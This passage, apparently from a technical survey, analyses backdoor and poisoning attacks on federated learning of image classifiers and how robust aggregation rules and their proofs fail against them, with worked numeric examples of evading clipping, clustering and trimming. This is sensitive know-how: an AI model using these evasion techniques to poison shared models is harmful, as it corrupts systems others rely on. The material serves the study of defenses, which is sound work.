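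Artificial triggers can get past a limit on update length even more easily. In *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, 2020), the malicious clients, 10% of the total, put a small plus sign in the corner of half their sandal pictures and labelled those pictures as sneakers. They did not scale their updates. With clothing pictures spread evenly over the clients, the attack success rate reached 100% under plain averaging, the median, FoolsGold, and averaging of clipped updates with added noise. Clipping removes little from an update of ordinary length, and no honest client has pictures with a plus sign that would teach the model to ignore it.

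On non-IID handwriting, where the trigger was meant to make the model read 1s as 7s, the median did slightly better. The model misread 82.3% of triggered digits under the median and 99.3% under averaging. An unattacked model already misread 21.1% of them, so the attack added less than these rates suggest. Ozdayi and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier results to the type of backdoor. An attacker who relabels natural inputs without adding a pattern has to scale up the update to overcome the honest clients, which makes it large enough to be clipped.

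Their own defense, robust learning rate, counts clients' votes on whether each parameter should move up or down. If the difference between the two counts is below a threshold, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the average. Suppose the threshold is 4 and nine honest clients are split five to four on a parameter. An attacker who votes with the majority makes it six to four, a difference of 2, so the server reverses the step. On the clothing pictures, this defense cut the attack success rate to 0%, or to 0.5% with clipping and noise, and reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage point. The method can do harm when honest clients often disagree, because the server then reverses many honest steps too.

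### FLAME's moving threshold

A hand-set limit on update length may be too loose later in training. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, found that honest updates became shorter over the rounds on all three datasets they measured. Their defense, also called FLAME, recalculates its limits in every round. It rejects updates that point in unusual directions, clips the remaining ones to the median length, and adds noise in proportion to that length.

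First, the server compares the directions of each pair of updates using cosine distance, which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, then looks for a dense group that contains more than half of the clients (at least six out of ten, for example), and the server rejects the clients outside it.

Some earlier defenses divided the updates into a fixed number of groups, usually two, and discarded the smaller one. An attacker can defeat this by planting several backdoors at once or by having some clients send random updates as decoys. With only two groups, malicious updates that differ greatly from one another can end up in the same group as honest ones. HDBSCAN can leave each of these malicious updates outside the main group.

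For the clipping step, the server takes the median length of all the updates in the round, including the rejected ones:

$$S_t=\mathrm{median}\{\lVert\Delta_1\rVert,\dots,\lVert\Delta_N\rVert\}$$

It multiplies each accepted update by $\min(1,\,S_t/\lVert\Delta_k\rVert)$ and averages the results. Finally it adds Gaussian noise to every parameter, with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\lambda S_t,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

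where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are the usual parameters of differential privacy, and smaller values mean more noise. If the median length halves, so does the noise.

Suppose nine honest clients send updates with lengths of 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.4. The attacker wants to move the model by a vector of length 2 and, since the round has ten clients, multiplies it by ten. The attacker's update now has a length of 20, and the median of the ten lengths is 1.05. If the update gets through the clustering step, the server shrinks it to the median length. After averaging over ten clients, the attacker's update moves the model only about 5% of the way to the backdoored model, whereas plain averaging would have moved it the whole way. Scaling by ten gained the attacker nothing, because the server would also have cut the original update of length 2 to 1.05.

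Scaling doesn't change an update's direction, so it can't help the update pass the first step either. (FLAME's pseudocode actually compares whole local models, and scaling does change their angles. If the shared model is (10, 0) and the update is (0, 1), the local model (10, 1) is about 6° away from the shared one. With the update scaled by ten, it is (10, 10), at 45°. This should make the scaled model easier to reject.)

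An attacker who fixes a modest update length in advance can also end up over FLAME's limit, because the median length changes during training. An update of length 1.0 is accepted in full while the median is 1.05, but if the median later drops to 0.3, the server scales the update down to 30% of its length. A server with a fixed bound of 1.05 would still accept it in full, though it is now more than three times as long as a typical honest update. The falling limit is particularly bad for model replacement, which works best near convergence, when the limit is lowest.

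The median update length lies within the range of honest lengths as long as more than half of the clients are honest. An attacker can still send an update of about that length in a direction close to the honest ones, and clustering and clipping will do little to stop it. Nguyen and colleagues rely on noise to handle such updates. They report that FLAME removed backdoors with negligible accuracy loss, but their proof about which updates need more noise covers only linear models, and for neural networks they rely on experiments.

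### Attackers who cannot choose their rounds

DBA assumes that the attacker can decide when its clients take part, but a server that samples clients at random prevents this. If four of 100 clients each hold one piece of the trigger and the server draws ten clients per round, all four will appear together only about once in 18,700 rounds. The attacker also can't schedule them across several rounds, and honest training may erase one piece before the server selects the next malicious client.

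*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that runs many attacks and defenses in a common set-up, measured the effect with plain averaging and random sampling. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, DBA's split trigger reached 37.8%, while one fixed trigger with the same number of pixels reached 58.2%. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, the split trigger reached 0.2% and the fixed trigger 65.2%. When the attackers took part as DBA's original design assumes, the split trigger became stronger and lasted longer. Random sampling can therefore make DBA fail even without a defense.

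Splitting the trigger also weakens the attack in itself, because the attackers no longer all contribute to the same change.

Neurotoxin, which avoids the parameters that honest clients change most, also works better when attackers coordinate. Dao and colleagues found that it was less effective when malicious clients had different data, because each client then avoided different parameters. If one attacker avoids the first two parameters and another avoids the next two, each trains its backdoor into the parameters the other avoids, and honest updates can erase more of the combined change. This problem doesn't appear in experiments where all the attackers share one dataset.

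### Planning for one round at a time

Random sampling also produces rounds with no attacker, which give honest clients time to weaken the backdoor. *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used 100 clients, five of them malicious, and sampled 10% of the clients in each round. About 58% of such rounds contain no attacker.

Li and colleagues call most hand-designed attacks myopic because the attacker looks for the best update in the current round and ignores later rounds and possible defenses. Their standard baseline used the training method from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, but without model replacement. The attackers trained on equal parts ordinary and triggered examples and sent the result unscaled. Every client had data from the same distribution.

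Under norm bounding, the baseline attack's backdoor accuracy rose slowly and never exceeded 50%. Under Krum and the median, it fluctuated as attackers took part in some rounds and not others, and it never settled at a high level. The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) stayed low throughout. The edge-case attack's method of training within a fixed distance of the global model did somewhat better. *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* proposes a reinforcement-learning attack that reached nearly 100% under all three defenses, so a backdoor was still possible despite them.

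The result under norm bounding depends on how tight the bound was, which the paper gives as 0.05 in the main text and 0.02 in the appendix. The attack also didn't scale its updates, unlike the one in Sun and colleagues' experiment. But a tight enough bound can slow even an unscaled attack. For example, a bound of 0.05 shrinks an update of length 0.2 to a quarter of its length, and honest clients may then remove the backdoor about as fast as the attackers insert it.

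A separate durability test gives better evidence on planning. The server used plain averaging, and attackers took part only in the first 100 rounds, during which all the tested attacks reached about 100%. By round 300, the standard attack, Neurotoxin and Anticipate had all dropped below 40%, while the reinforcement-learning attack, which optimizes for later rounds, was still at 80%. Anticipate also simulates later rounds, but only a few, so it counts as short-sighted over 200 rounds.

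Planning ahead does not help much if the attacker assumes the wrong aggregation rule. Li and colleagues say that Anticipate fails under Krum and the median because it assumes plain averaging. Their own attack also failed when they trained it for averaging and ran it against norm bounding. The standard attack may therefore have done poorly against the three defenses more because the attacker did not know the defense than because the attacker planned for only one round.

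### Backdoors that do not survive cleaning

A post-training defense may remove a backdoor after it gets into the shared model. Li and colleagues tested two such defenses on models trained with plain averaging. Neuron clipping limits how strongly each neuron can respond to an input. Pruning removes neurons, usually those that hardly respond to ordinary inputs. Both sharply reduced the standard attack's backdoor accuracy.

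Capping a neuron's output can stop a backdoor. Suppose a neuron's output never exceeds 2 on ordinary pictures but reaches 9 when the trigger is present. The model multiplies this output by 0.5 and adds it to the score of the attacker's chosen label, which is otherwise 3 points behind the correct label. The trigger adds 4.5 points, so the model picks the attacker's label. If the server caps the neuron's output at 2, the trigger adds only 1 point and the model picks the correct label, while its behaviour on ordinary pictures stays the same. Deleting the neuron would also stop the backdoor, but it would change scores on ordinary pictures by up to 1 point.

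An attacker who only considers training has no reason to avoid this weakness. Methods that help a backdoor survive honest training might even make it worse, because the parameters that honest clients rarely change may belong to neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate, and pruning removes those neurons. The comparison doesn't include Neurotoxin, so this is only a possibility.

Li and colleagues claim that no existing attack can overcome post-training defenses, but their results for neuron clipping and pruning compare only the standard attack with their own, so it is unclear how edge-case backdoors or DBA would do. Wang and colleagues object that pruning requires clean data that represents all the clients, which a server in federated learning usually does not have. They also question whether collecting such data would be compatible with the clients' privacy.

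### Fixed triggers in a common test

The causes above can explain why particular attacks failed, but they don't establish that hand-designed attacks fail in general. Dao and colleagues provide a useful check because they ran the same attacks against many defenses. On CIFAR-10, they trained a model for 2,000 rounds without an attack, switched on the defense and trained for another 300 rounds, then attacked over the next 300. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, the data were non-IID, and the server sampled ten clients per round. The attackers did not know the aggregation rule. They poisoned 20 of the 64 examples in each training batch and did not scale their updates.

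The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack for the repeated attacks. A3FL and IBA optimize the trigger against the current shared model during training. The last column is from a different experiment, in which the malicious clients took part in only one round and scaled their updates for model replacement.

| Defense | Fixed trigger | DBA | Edge-case | A3FL | IBA | Fixed trigger, single scaled attack |
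|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain averaging | 58.2 | 37.8 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 9.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Median | 59.5 | 16.2 | 50.7 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 49.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 42.3 | 57.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 1.8 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 100.0 | 75.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | 3.4 | 35.4 | 60.5 | 100.0 | not reported |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3 | 23.4 | 2.8 | 64.5 | 60.8 | 0.0 |
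| FLAME | 84.2 | 49.6 | 58.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 | not reported |

The fixed trigger, one of the simplest backdoors, failed against Krum but succeeded against the trimmed mean and FLAME. Under the trimmed mean, its success rate fell below 50% within about 20 rounds after the attack ended. This quick decline is consistent with the problem of planning for one round, but it doesn't protect anyone who uses the model during the attack.

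FLAME's result is surprising because Nguyen and colleagues designed it to stop any kind of backdoor. In the benchmark it caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates, and 4.1% of the updates it rejected were malicious. Rejecting updates at random would have done better, because in rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of the updates would be malicious on average. The malicious updates were apparently closer to the majority than many honest ones. Removing honest updates increased the attacker's influence. If the server rejects four honest updates out of ten, a remaining malicious update counts for one sixth of the average instead of one tenth.

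It is unclear how far this reflects FLAME itself. Dao and colleagues warn that its clustering is sensitive to settings and that errors in their implementation could make it reject honest updates. On FEMNIST, FLAME detected 69.4% of the malicious updates with a fixed trigger, but most of the updates it rejected were still honest.

Comparisons with plain averaging also need care. Dao and colleagues set the server's learning rate to 0.1 for the methods that use one, and found that a low rate slows the backdoor. This may explain part of the gap between 58.2% for averaging and 82.6% for the trimmed mean.

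### Why the order reverses

Against the single scaled attack, the trimmed mean did very well and Krum did badly. The trimmed mean limits what an attacker can do in one round but gives every client some influence, while Krum selects one update and ignores the rest.

In an example round with ten clients, the nine honest values for one parameter run from −0.4 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1, so they sum to zero. The attacker wants to raise the parameter by 0.2. In the repeated attack it sends 0.2, and the plain mean rises by 0.02. The trimmed mean with $b=1$ drops −0.4 and 0.4 and rises by 0.025, so trimming doesn't weaken the attack. Each step is small, but the steps can add up, because about 200 of the 300 rounds in the benchmark's set-up would include at least one attacker.

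In the single attack, the attacker multiplies its value by ten and sends 2.0. The plain mean rises by 0.2, but the trimmed mean drops the 2.0 and rises by only 0.05. Honest training can then gradually undo the change because no further attacks reinforce it. Norm clipping works in a similar way, which fits its 0.0% against the single attack and 48.9% against the repeated one.

Under Krum, a malicious update has a large effect if the server selects it and none otherwise, so an attacker can't build up influence by repeatedly sending small updates that aren't selected. Dao and colleagues report that the scaled updates were far from the honest ones but closer to one another, which led Krum to choose one of them.

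This only works if enough malicious updates are in the same round. With ten updates and $f=3$, Krum scores each update on its five nearest neighbours. A lone scaled update would score very badly, and it would take six similar ones for each to have five close neighbours. Six attackers out of ten would also overwhelm the trimmed mean, which doesn't fit its 0.8%. Four attackers could be enough if the server had set $f$ to 5, because Krum would then use only three neighbours, but that setting breaks Krum's condition $2f+2<N$. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on details of the set-up.

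The reversal also did not appear on handwritten characters. There, the single scaled attack reached 87.6% under plain averaging, but only 0.6% under Krum, 0.5% under the trimmed mean and 0.7% under the median. Krum therefore failed against a single scaled attack on only one of the two datasets, while the trimmed mean and norm clipping stopped that attack on both.

### What optimized triggers change

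IBA reached a 100% success rate under every defense in the table except robust learning rate, but some of this success doesn't come from a backdoor. Dao and colleagues found that optimized triggers already succeeded up to 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 before the attackers had poisoned the model. An optimized trigger can fool an unpoisoned model by resembling features of the chosen class, and none of these aggregation rules is designed to prevent that.

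A3FL succeeded almost completely under the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME, but its success rate was only 31.9% under Krum. On FEMNIST, A3FL reached only 3.4% under Krum, while IBA again reached 100%. Optimizing the trigger therefore helped in most comparisons but did not always defeat the defense.

The low rates for robust learning rate also came with a large loss of main-task accuracy, which fell from 74.8% to 27.9% on FEMNIST without any attack. This was a far larger drop than Ozdayi and colleagues had found in their own tests. Krum's accuracy was 68.2% and the median's was 54.1%. Multi-Krum had an advantage because the benchmark gave the server the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not know.

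### The attacks and defenses that the claim covers

The evidence for failure is strongest when the attacker relies on one heavily scaled update and the server uses the trimmed mean or norm clipping, though Sun and colleagues' experiment showed that the clipping bound has to be tight. Repeated attacks with a fixed, unscaled trigger fail against Krum on both image datasets, at 5.1% and 0.2%, and against the benchmark's version of Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10. DBA under random sampling also fails against Krum on both datasets and, to a lesser extent, against norm clipping and the median on CIFAR-10.

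Li and colleagues also tested the standard unscaled attack against a very tight norm bound, and against neuron clipping and pruning after plain averaging. Their results support the claim for a set-up with half as many attackers as the benchmark and the same data distribution for every client.

The claim does not cover a fixed trigger that attackers train into the model over many rounds when the server uses the median, the trimmed mean or FLAME with non-IID photographs. It also doesn't cover edge-case backdoors in general. Wang and colleagues got these backdoors past every defense they tried by tuning the length of the updates. In the benchmark, edge-case backdoors reached 96.5% under Krum on FEMNIST, compared with 91.6% under plain averaging.

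## What do the proofs for robust aggregation rules guarantee?

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all have convergence proofs, yet each failed to stop some backdoors in the benchmark of Dao and colleagues. Those results are compatible with the proofs, because the proofs assume conditions that federated learning often violates and don't cover triggers.

The proofs also assume that each honest client sends one gradient, the direction in which the error on its data rises fastest at the current model, and that the server steps the opposite way. In federated averaging, clients usually train for many steps before they send anything, and the original theorems for these three rules do not cover that case.

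### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution and are correct on average. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $d$ the number of parameters. If honest values scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ on each parameter, an honest gradient typically lies $\sqrt d\,\sigma$ away from $g$. The theorem applies if $2f+2<N$ and

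$$\eta\,\sqrt d\,\sigma<\lVert g\rVert,\qquad \eta^2=2h+\frac{2f\,\big[(f+1)(h-1)-1\big]}{h-f-2}$$

where $h=N-f$ is the number of honest clients. Krum's output $K$ then points, on average, at least partly in the right direction:

$$\langle \mathbb{E}K,\,g\rangle\ \ge\ \Big(1-\frac{\eta\sqrt d\,\sigma}{\lVert g\rVert}\Big)\lVert g\rVert^2>0$$

In the earlier example with one parameter, five honest clients sent 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.14. With six clients and $f=1$, $\eta$ is 4.1 and the left side of the condition is 0.58. This is below 1.0, so the theorem applies and guarantees at least 42% of the full step on average. With 20 clients and $f=4$, $\eta$ rises to about 9.5, so the noise has to stay below roughly a tenth of the gradient's length. Clients can reduce the noise by using larger batches, since averaging over 100 examples cuts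 it to a tenth.

The hard case in the proof is a round in which Krum selects an attacker's update. That update's score can't be higher than any honest client's score. Each honest client's score counts its $N-f-2$ nearest neighbours and leaves out the other $f+1$ clients. At most $f$ of those left out are malicious, so at least one is honest, and no attacker among the neighbours is further away than that honest client. Distances between honest clients therefore limit the selected update's score, which in turn limits its distance from the honest updates. This limit is a multiple of the noise in the honest updates, so the noisier they are, the further from them an attacker's selected update can be.

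The noise condition usually fails before training ends, because the gradient shrinks towards zero near a minimum while the noise remains. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their convergence theorem as showing that the model reaches a region where $\lVert g\rVert\le\eta\sqrt d\,\sigma$, which they call "almost flat". With 20 clients and $f=4$, the gradient in this region can still be nine times as long as the typical noise.

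Later proofs improved on this. *A simplified convergence theory for Byzantine resilient stochastic gradient descent* (2022) gives convergence rates under more realistic assumptions. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changes one step of Multi-Krum so that it tolerates any $f<N/2$. For a similar change to Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) bounds the squared distance between the output and the honest average by

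$$\kappa=6\Big(1+\frac{f}{N-2f}\Big)$$

times the variance of the honest updates. With 20 clients and $f=4$, $\kappa$ is 8, so the output is at most 2.8 standard deviations from the honest average. That is much tighter than 9.5, but the error can still be larger than the noise.

### Median and trimmed mean

Yin and colleagues studied how close the final model can get to the best possible one when data is limited. Each of $N$ clients holds $n$ examples, all from the same distribution, and a share $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on $d$, the errors are

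$$\text{median: }\ \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}+\frac1n\qquad\qquad \text{trimmed mean: }\ \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

The term with $\alpha$ comes from the attackers, and $1/\sqrt{nN}$ comes from having only $nN$ examples in total. The extra $1/n$ appears because the median of skewed values differs from their average. Yin and colleagues proved that, for strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a minimum amount of curvature everywhere), no method can improve on the trimmed mean's two terms, up to constants and logarithms.

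The formulas give these values when 10% of clients are malicious:

| Clients | Examples per client | Attackers' term | Limited-data term | Median's extra term |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.100 |

If the malicious share stays the same, adding clients doesn't reduce the attackers' term, but adding data per client does, because the honest gradients are then closer together. When each client has very little data, as many phones do, the median's extra term dominates and the trimmed mean has the better guarantee. But the trimmed mean requires the server to know an upper limit on $\alpha$, and its theorem requires very large gradient values to be exponentially rare. The median's theorem requires only limits on the variance and skewness.

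It also requires a great many clients. The condition is

$$\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(1+nN\hat L D)}{N(1-\alpha)}}+0.4748\,\frac{S}{\sqrt n}\ \le\ \frac12-\epsilon$$

where $S$ limits the skewness, $\hat L$ and $D$ describe the smoothness of the loss and the size of the parameter space, and $\epsilon$ is a positive margin. The square root has to stay below one half, so $N$ must be more than four times $d$, before counting the logarithm. For a model with a million parameters, that means over four million clients in every round. The trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound grows in proportion to $d$. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) writes the attackers' term as $\alpha\sqrt d/\sqrt n$ for the median and $\alpha d/\sqrt n$ for the trimmed mean. For a large neural network, bounds of this size say little about the accuracy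 to expect.

Yin and colleagues' experiment was closer to the theorem's assumptions. They split handwritten digits at random among 40 machines and trained a simple linear classifier. On 5% of the machines, they replaced each label $y$ with $9-y$. Accuracy was 88.0% without attackers. With them, it was 76.8% under plain averaging, 87.2% under the median and 86.9% under the trimmed mean. But the attackers only changed labels in this fixed way and did not search for the most harmful value that the aggregation rule would accept.

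### A step in the wrong direction

Suppose training has progressed since the earlier example and every honest value has dropped by 0.99. The honest clients now send −0.19, −0.09, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.21. They disagree as much as before, but their average is only 0.01. One attacker also sends −0.19, so the sorted values are

$$-0.19,\ -0.19,\ -0.09,\ 0.01,\ 0.11,\ 0.21$$

The median is the average of −0.09 and 0.01, which is −0.04. The trimmed mean drops one −0.19 and the 0.21, and the rest also average −0.04. The honest clients' updates alone would have produced a small step up, but the server takes a larger step down.

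The bias is 0.05, as in the earlier example. There it only reduced a step of 1.0 to 0.95, but here it is five times the honest average. Krum with $f=1$ does worse and selects −0.09. The plain mean, −0.023, also has the wrong sign, but it is closer to the honest average than the output of any of the three robust rules.

The server can't filter out the attacker's value, because an honest client sent the same one. The median and trimmed mean still meet the guarantee in their proofs, since their output stays within the range of the honest clients' values. Krum's theorem doesn't apply here, because its condition would require 0.58 to be less than 0.01.

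One reversed step on one parameter does little damage because the parameter was barely changing. The damage can become serious if the attacker reverses steps on many parameters or over many rounds.

### Flat points that are bad models

For neural networks, whose loss is not convex, Yin and colleagues prove only that the gradient becomes small in at least one round. Blanchard and colleagues prove the same kind of result for Krum. A small gradient means that the loss is nearly flat at that point, which can happen where the loss is still high as well as at a minimum.

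An attacker can also keep the model near a saddle point, where the loss is level but falls in some direction. The loss $x^2-y^2$ has a saddle point at (0, 0) because it falls as $y$ moves away from zero. At $y=0.005$, honest clients want on average to raise $y$ by 0.01. If their values scatter as in the last example, the attacker turns the step into −0.04, and the server moves $y$ back towards zero. Once $y$ is negative, the attacker can copy the highest honest value instead of the lowest. The model may then stay near the saddle point, though honest training would have moved it away.

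A model can be at a true minimum of the honest loss and still contain a backdoor. Suppose a model multiplies an ordinary feature by $u$ and a trigger feature by $v$, then adds the results. Honest data never contains the trigger, so the second feature is always zero and the honest loss depends only on $u$. If $u=1$ is best, then $(1,0)$ and $(1,10)$ have the same loss and accuracy on honest data, and the gradient is zero at both. The second model responds strongly to the trigger, but both models satisfy a theorem that guarantees convergence on the honest loss.

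In such a small model, the median would keep $v$ at zero because every honest client sends exactly zero for it. In a neural network, most weights help process both ordinary and triggered inputs. Honest clients send differing values for those weights, which gives an attacker room to change them.

If the trigger is a rare natural input, the backdoor raises the honest loss, but only slightly. For example, if one picture in 100,000 is of the attacker's chosen kind and the backdoor raises the loss on each such picture by 5, the average loss rises by 0.00005. A theorem that guaranteed an average loss within 0.001 of the best possible would still allow this backdoor. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) describe backdoors as "orthogonal" to the attacks their theory covers and as an open challenge.

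### Small shifts in many parameters

El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that convergence is not enough in models with many parameters. If honest updates have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ on each of $d$ parameters, two of them are about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so Krum has to tolerate distances of this size. An attacker can change a single parameter by that distance, as in the earlier example with a million parameters, or spread the change over all of them.

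For the second option, suppose that on every parameter the five honest clients hold the values −0.19, −0.09, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.21 in random order. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about $0.05d$. An attacker sends −0.14 on every parameter, which is 0.15 below the honest average. Its squared distance from an honest update is about

$$(0.02+0.15^2)\,d=0.0425\,d$$

where 0.02 is the variance of the honest values. The attacker is closer to the honest clients than they are to one another, because its update contains no random noise. Krum with $f=1$ therefore adopts it. The resulting bias is 0.15 on each parameter, and its total length is $0.15\sqrt d$, or 1.5 for 100 parameters and 150 for a million. With a million parameters, the honest average itself has a length of only 10.

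The median and trimmed mean handle each parameter separately, so they don't have this weakness, but their small errors still add up. An attacker who sends the lowest honest value for every parameter shifts each one by 0.05, which over a million parameters amounts to a Euclidean distance of 50.

El Mhamdi and colleagues designed Bulyan mainly to stop an attacker from putting all of a malicious update's distance from the honest updates into one parameter. After selecting updates with Krum, the server averages only the values closest to the median on each parameter, so it discards a value that is off by 10 when the others differ by 0.01. They prove that the error on any single parameter is at most on the order of $\sigma_{\text{total}}/\sqrt d$, where $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ is the spread of a whole honest update and $d$ is the number of parameters. With a spread of 10 and a million parameters,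 this is about 0.01, while Krum alone allows an error of around 10 on one parameter.

However, $d$ errors of size $\sigma_{\text{total}}/\sqrt d$ can still add up to $\sigma_{\text{total}}$. Bulyan's check on each parameter also has no basis for rejecting a value such as −0.14 when honest values run from −0.19 to 0.21. According to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), Bulyan's proof has the same noise condition as Krum's, so it stops applying at the same stage of training. Some later rules aim to keep the total error from growing with the dimension.

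### Small shifts over many rounds

A small bias can also build up over time if attackers keep pushing in the same direction. Take the loss $\mu w^2/2$, where $\mu$ sets how steeply the loss rises on either side of zero. The honest clients' gradient, $\mu w$, pulls $w$ back towards zero. Under a constant bias of 0.05, the model settles where the two balance, at $w=0.05/\mu$, which is 0.05 when $\mu=1$ but 5 when $\mu=0.01$. Where the loss is flat, nothing pulls the model back, and with a learning rate of 1 it drifts by 50 in 1,000 rounds.

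Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule can fully prevent this if it ignores earlier rounds. Let $\delta$ be the malicious share of clients and $\sigma^2$ now the variance of a whole honest gradient. For any such rule there is a strongly convex problem on which the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least the order of

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

The result covers the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, all of which would give the same output if clients swapped identities between rounds. More training doesn't remove the error, which is larger when the loss function is flatter.

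Robust aggregation can't remove all error because attackers can imitate the normal variation among honest clients. Suppose there are 100 clients. In the first case, all are honest, and each sends 1 with a probability of 5% and 0 otherwise, so the true average is 0.05. In the second, 90 honest clients always send 0, so the true average is 0, while ten attackers send about five 1s per round between them, varying the number to match the first case. A server that looks at one round without considering who sent what can't distinguish the two cases, so it must give the same estimate in both. Since the true averages differ by 0.05, that estimate is off by at least 0.025 in one of the cases, and the error recurs every round.

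A server that kept records could distinguish the two situations. After 100 rounds, nearly every client in the first would have sent a 1 at least once, while in the second the same 90 clients would never have sent one. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore propose that clients send a running average of their past gradients (momentum), which cancels out honest noise and makes a consistent push easier to detect.

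The attackers in this example can't match the first situation perfectly, since about one round in 100 would require more than ten 1s. For a similar reason, the theorem requires at least $4(1+\log t)$ attackers for $t$ rounds of training, which is 32 for 1,000 rounds. It also shows only that a bad problem exists, not how much accuracy a particular network would lose. In the same paper's experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs, with five attackers among 25 clients, every robust rule tested without momentum lost considerable accuracy to the repeated small shifts of *A Little Is Enough* (2019).

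Memory helps only if the same clients take part repeatedly. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the set of malicious clients never changes, and they note that if it could change every round, the lower bound would apply to every method. In a deployment with ten million phones and 1,000 per round, each phone takes part about once in 10,000 rounds. The server would have almost no history for any phone, even if the set of malicious phones stayed the same.

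### Clients with different data

The original proofs for Krum, the median and the trimmed mean assume that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. *Fixing by Mixing* later gave a bound for Krum without this assumption, but the bound grows with the variance of the honest updates, which non-IID data increases. Even when clients share a distribution, the rules can fail without an attacker. When an odd number of honest clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability, the true average is zero, but Krum, the median and Bulyan return +1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues found a similar effect on handwritten digits when half of the examples belonged to one class, a quarter to a second and so on, and each client used one example at a time. Under the median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates), accuracy reached only 75%, the share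 of the two largest classes. The trimmed mean did not have this limit.

Larger batches solve this problem when clients have similar data, because each client's batch then contains a mixture of classes. They don't help if each client has only a few classes. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) compared the two cases on digits. The table's first two accuracy columns are from runs with unbalanced classes and no attackers. The other two are from runs with balanced classes, where five of the 25 clients were attackers who all copied one honest client's update, much like the attacker who sent −0.19 above.

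| Rule | Similar data, no attack | Non-IID, no attack | Similar data, copying | Non-IID, copying |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 92.9% | 78.9% |

With non-IID data, all three robust rules did worse than plain averaging, both with and without attackers. When honest clients differ, attackers who copy one honest client's update give that client's data far too much weight. Copying hardly matters when honest clients are similar, because the copied update is close to the average anyway.

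Non-IID data also sets a limit that no aggregation rule can overcome. Suppose a server has 100 clients and allows for up to ten attackers. In every round, 90 clients pull a parameter towards 0 and the same ten clients pull it towards 1. The right value is 0 if the ten are malicious and 0.1 if they are honest clients with unusual data. The server receives the same updates from the same clients in both cases, so it can't distinguish them by keeping records or training for longer. Any value it chooses is wrong by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases.

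More generally, let a share $\delta$ of clients want a value at a distance $D$ from everyone else's. The two possible answers are $\delta D$ apart, so the error is at least $\delta D/2$ in one case. If all the clients are honest, the variance between them is $\zeta^2=\delta(1-\delta)D^2$, which gives

$$\text{squared error}\ \ge\ \frac{\delta^2D^2}{4}=\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4(1-\delta)}\ \ge\ \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4}$$

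In the example, $\zeta^2$ is 0.09 and the middle expression is 0.0025, or $0.05^2$. The unavoidable error grows with both the share of malicious clients and the differences between honest clients. When a server errs on the side of safety, its mistakes harm unusual honest clients. Krum, for example, rejected honest clients that had correctly labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes.

Karimireddy and colleagues likewise conclude from their lower bounds that convergence to the exact optimum may be impossible with non-IID data. Their method, bucketing, reduces the avoidable part of the error. The server divides the updates into small random groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. Groups of two halve the variance the rule must handle, but they can double the share of malicious inputs, since two attackers among 20 clients can spoil two of the ten averages.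 With a suitable group size, Krum's expected squared error is proportional to the share of malicious clients, provided this share is below a quarter.

The lower bound does not apply to models with enough parameters to fit every honest client's data at once. All honest gradients are then zero at the same point, so the differences between clients disappear there. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the exact optimum in this case. However, a model that flexible can usually fit the attacker's triggered examples too, so reaching the optimum on honest data does not rule out a backdoor.

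## How do attackers who know the rule ruin a model's accuracy?

The proofs allow a robust rule's output to lie some distance from the honest average. An untargeted attacker tries to use up as much of that distance as possible in every round. Most published attacks of this kind start from the average honest update $\bar\Delta$ and add a multiple $\gamma$ of some harmful direction $p$:

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}}=\bar\Delta+\gamma\,p$$

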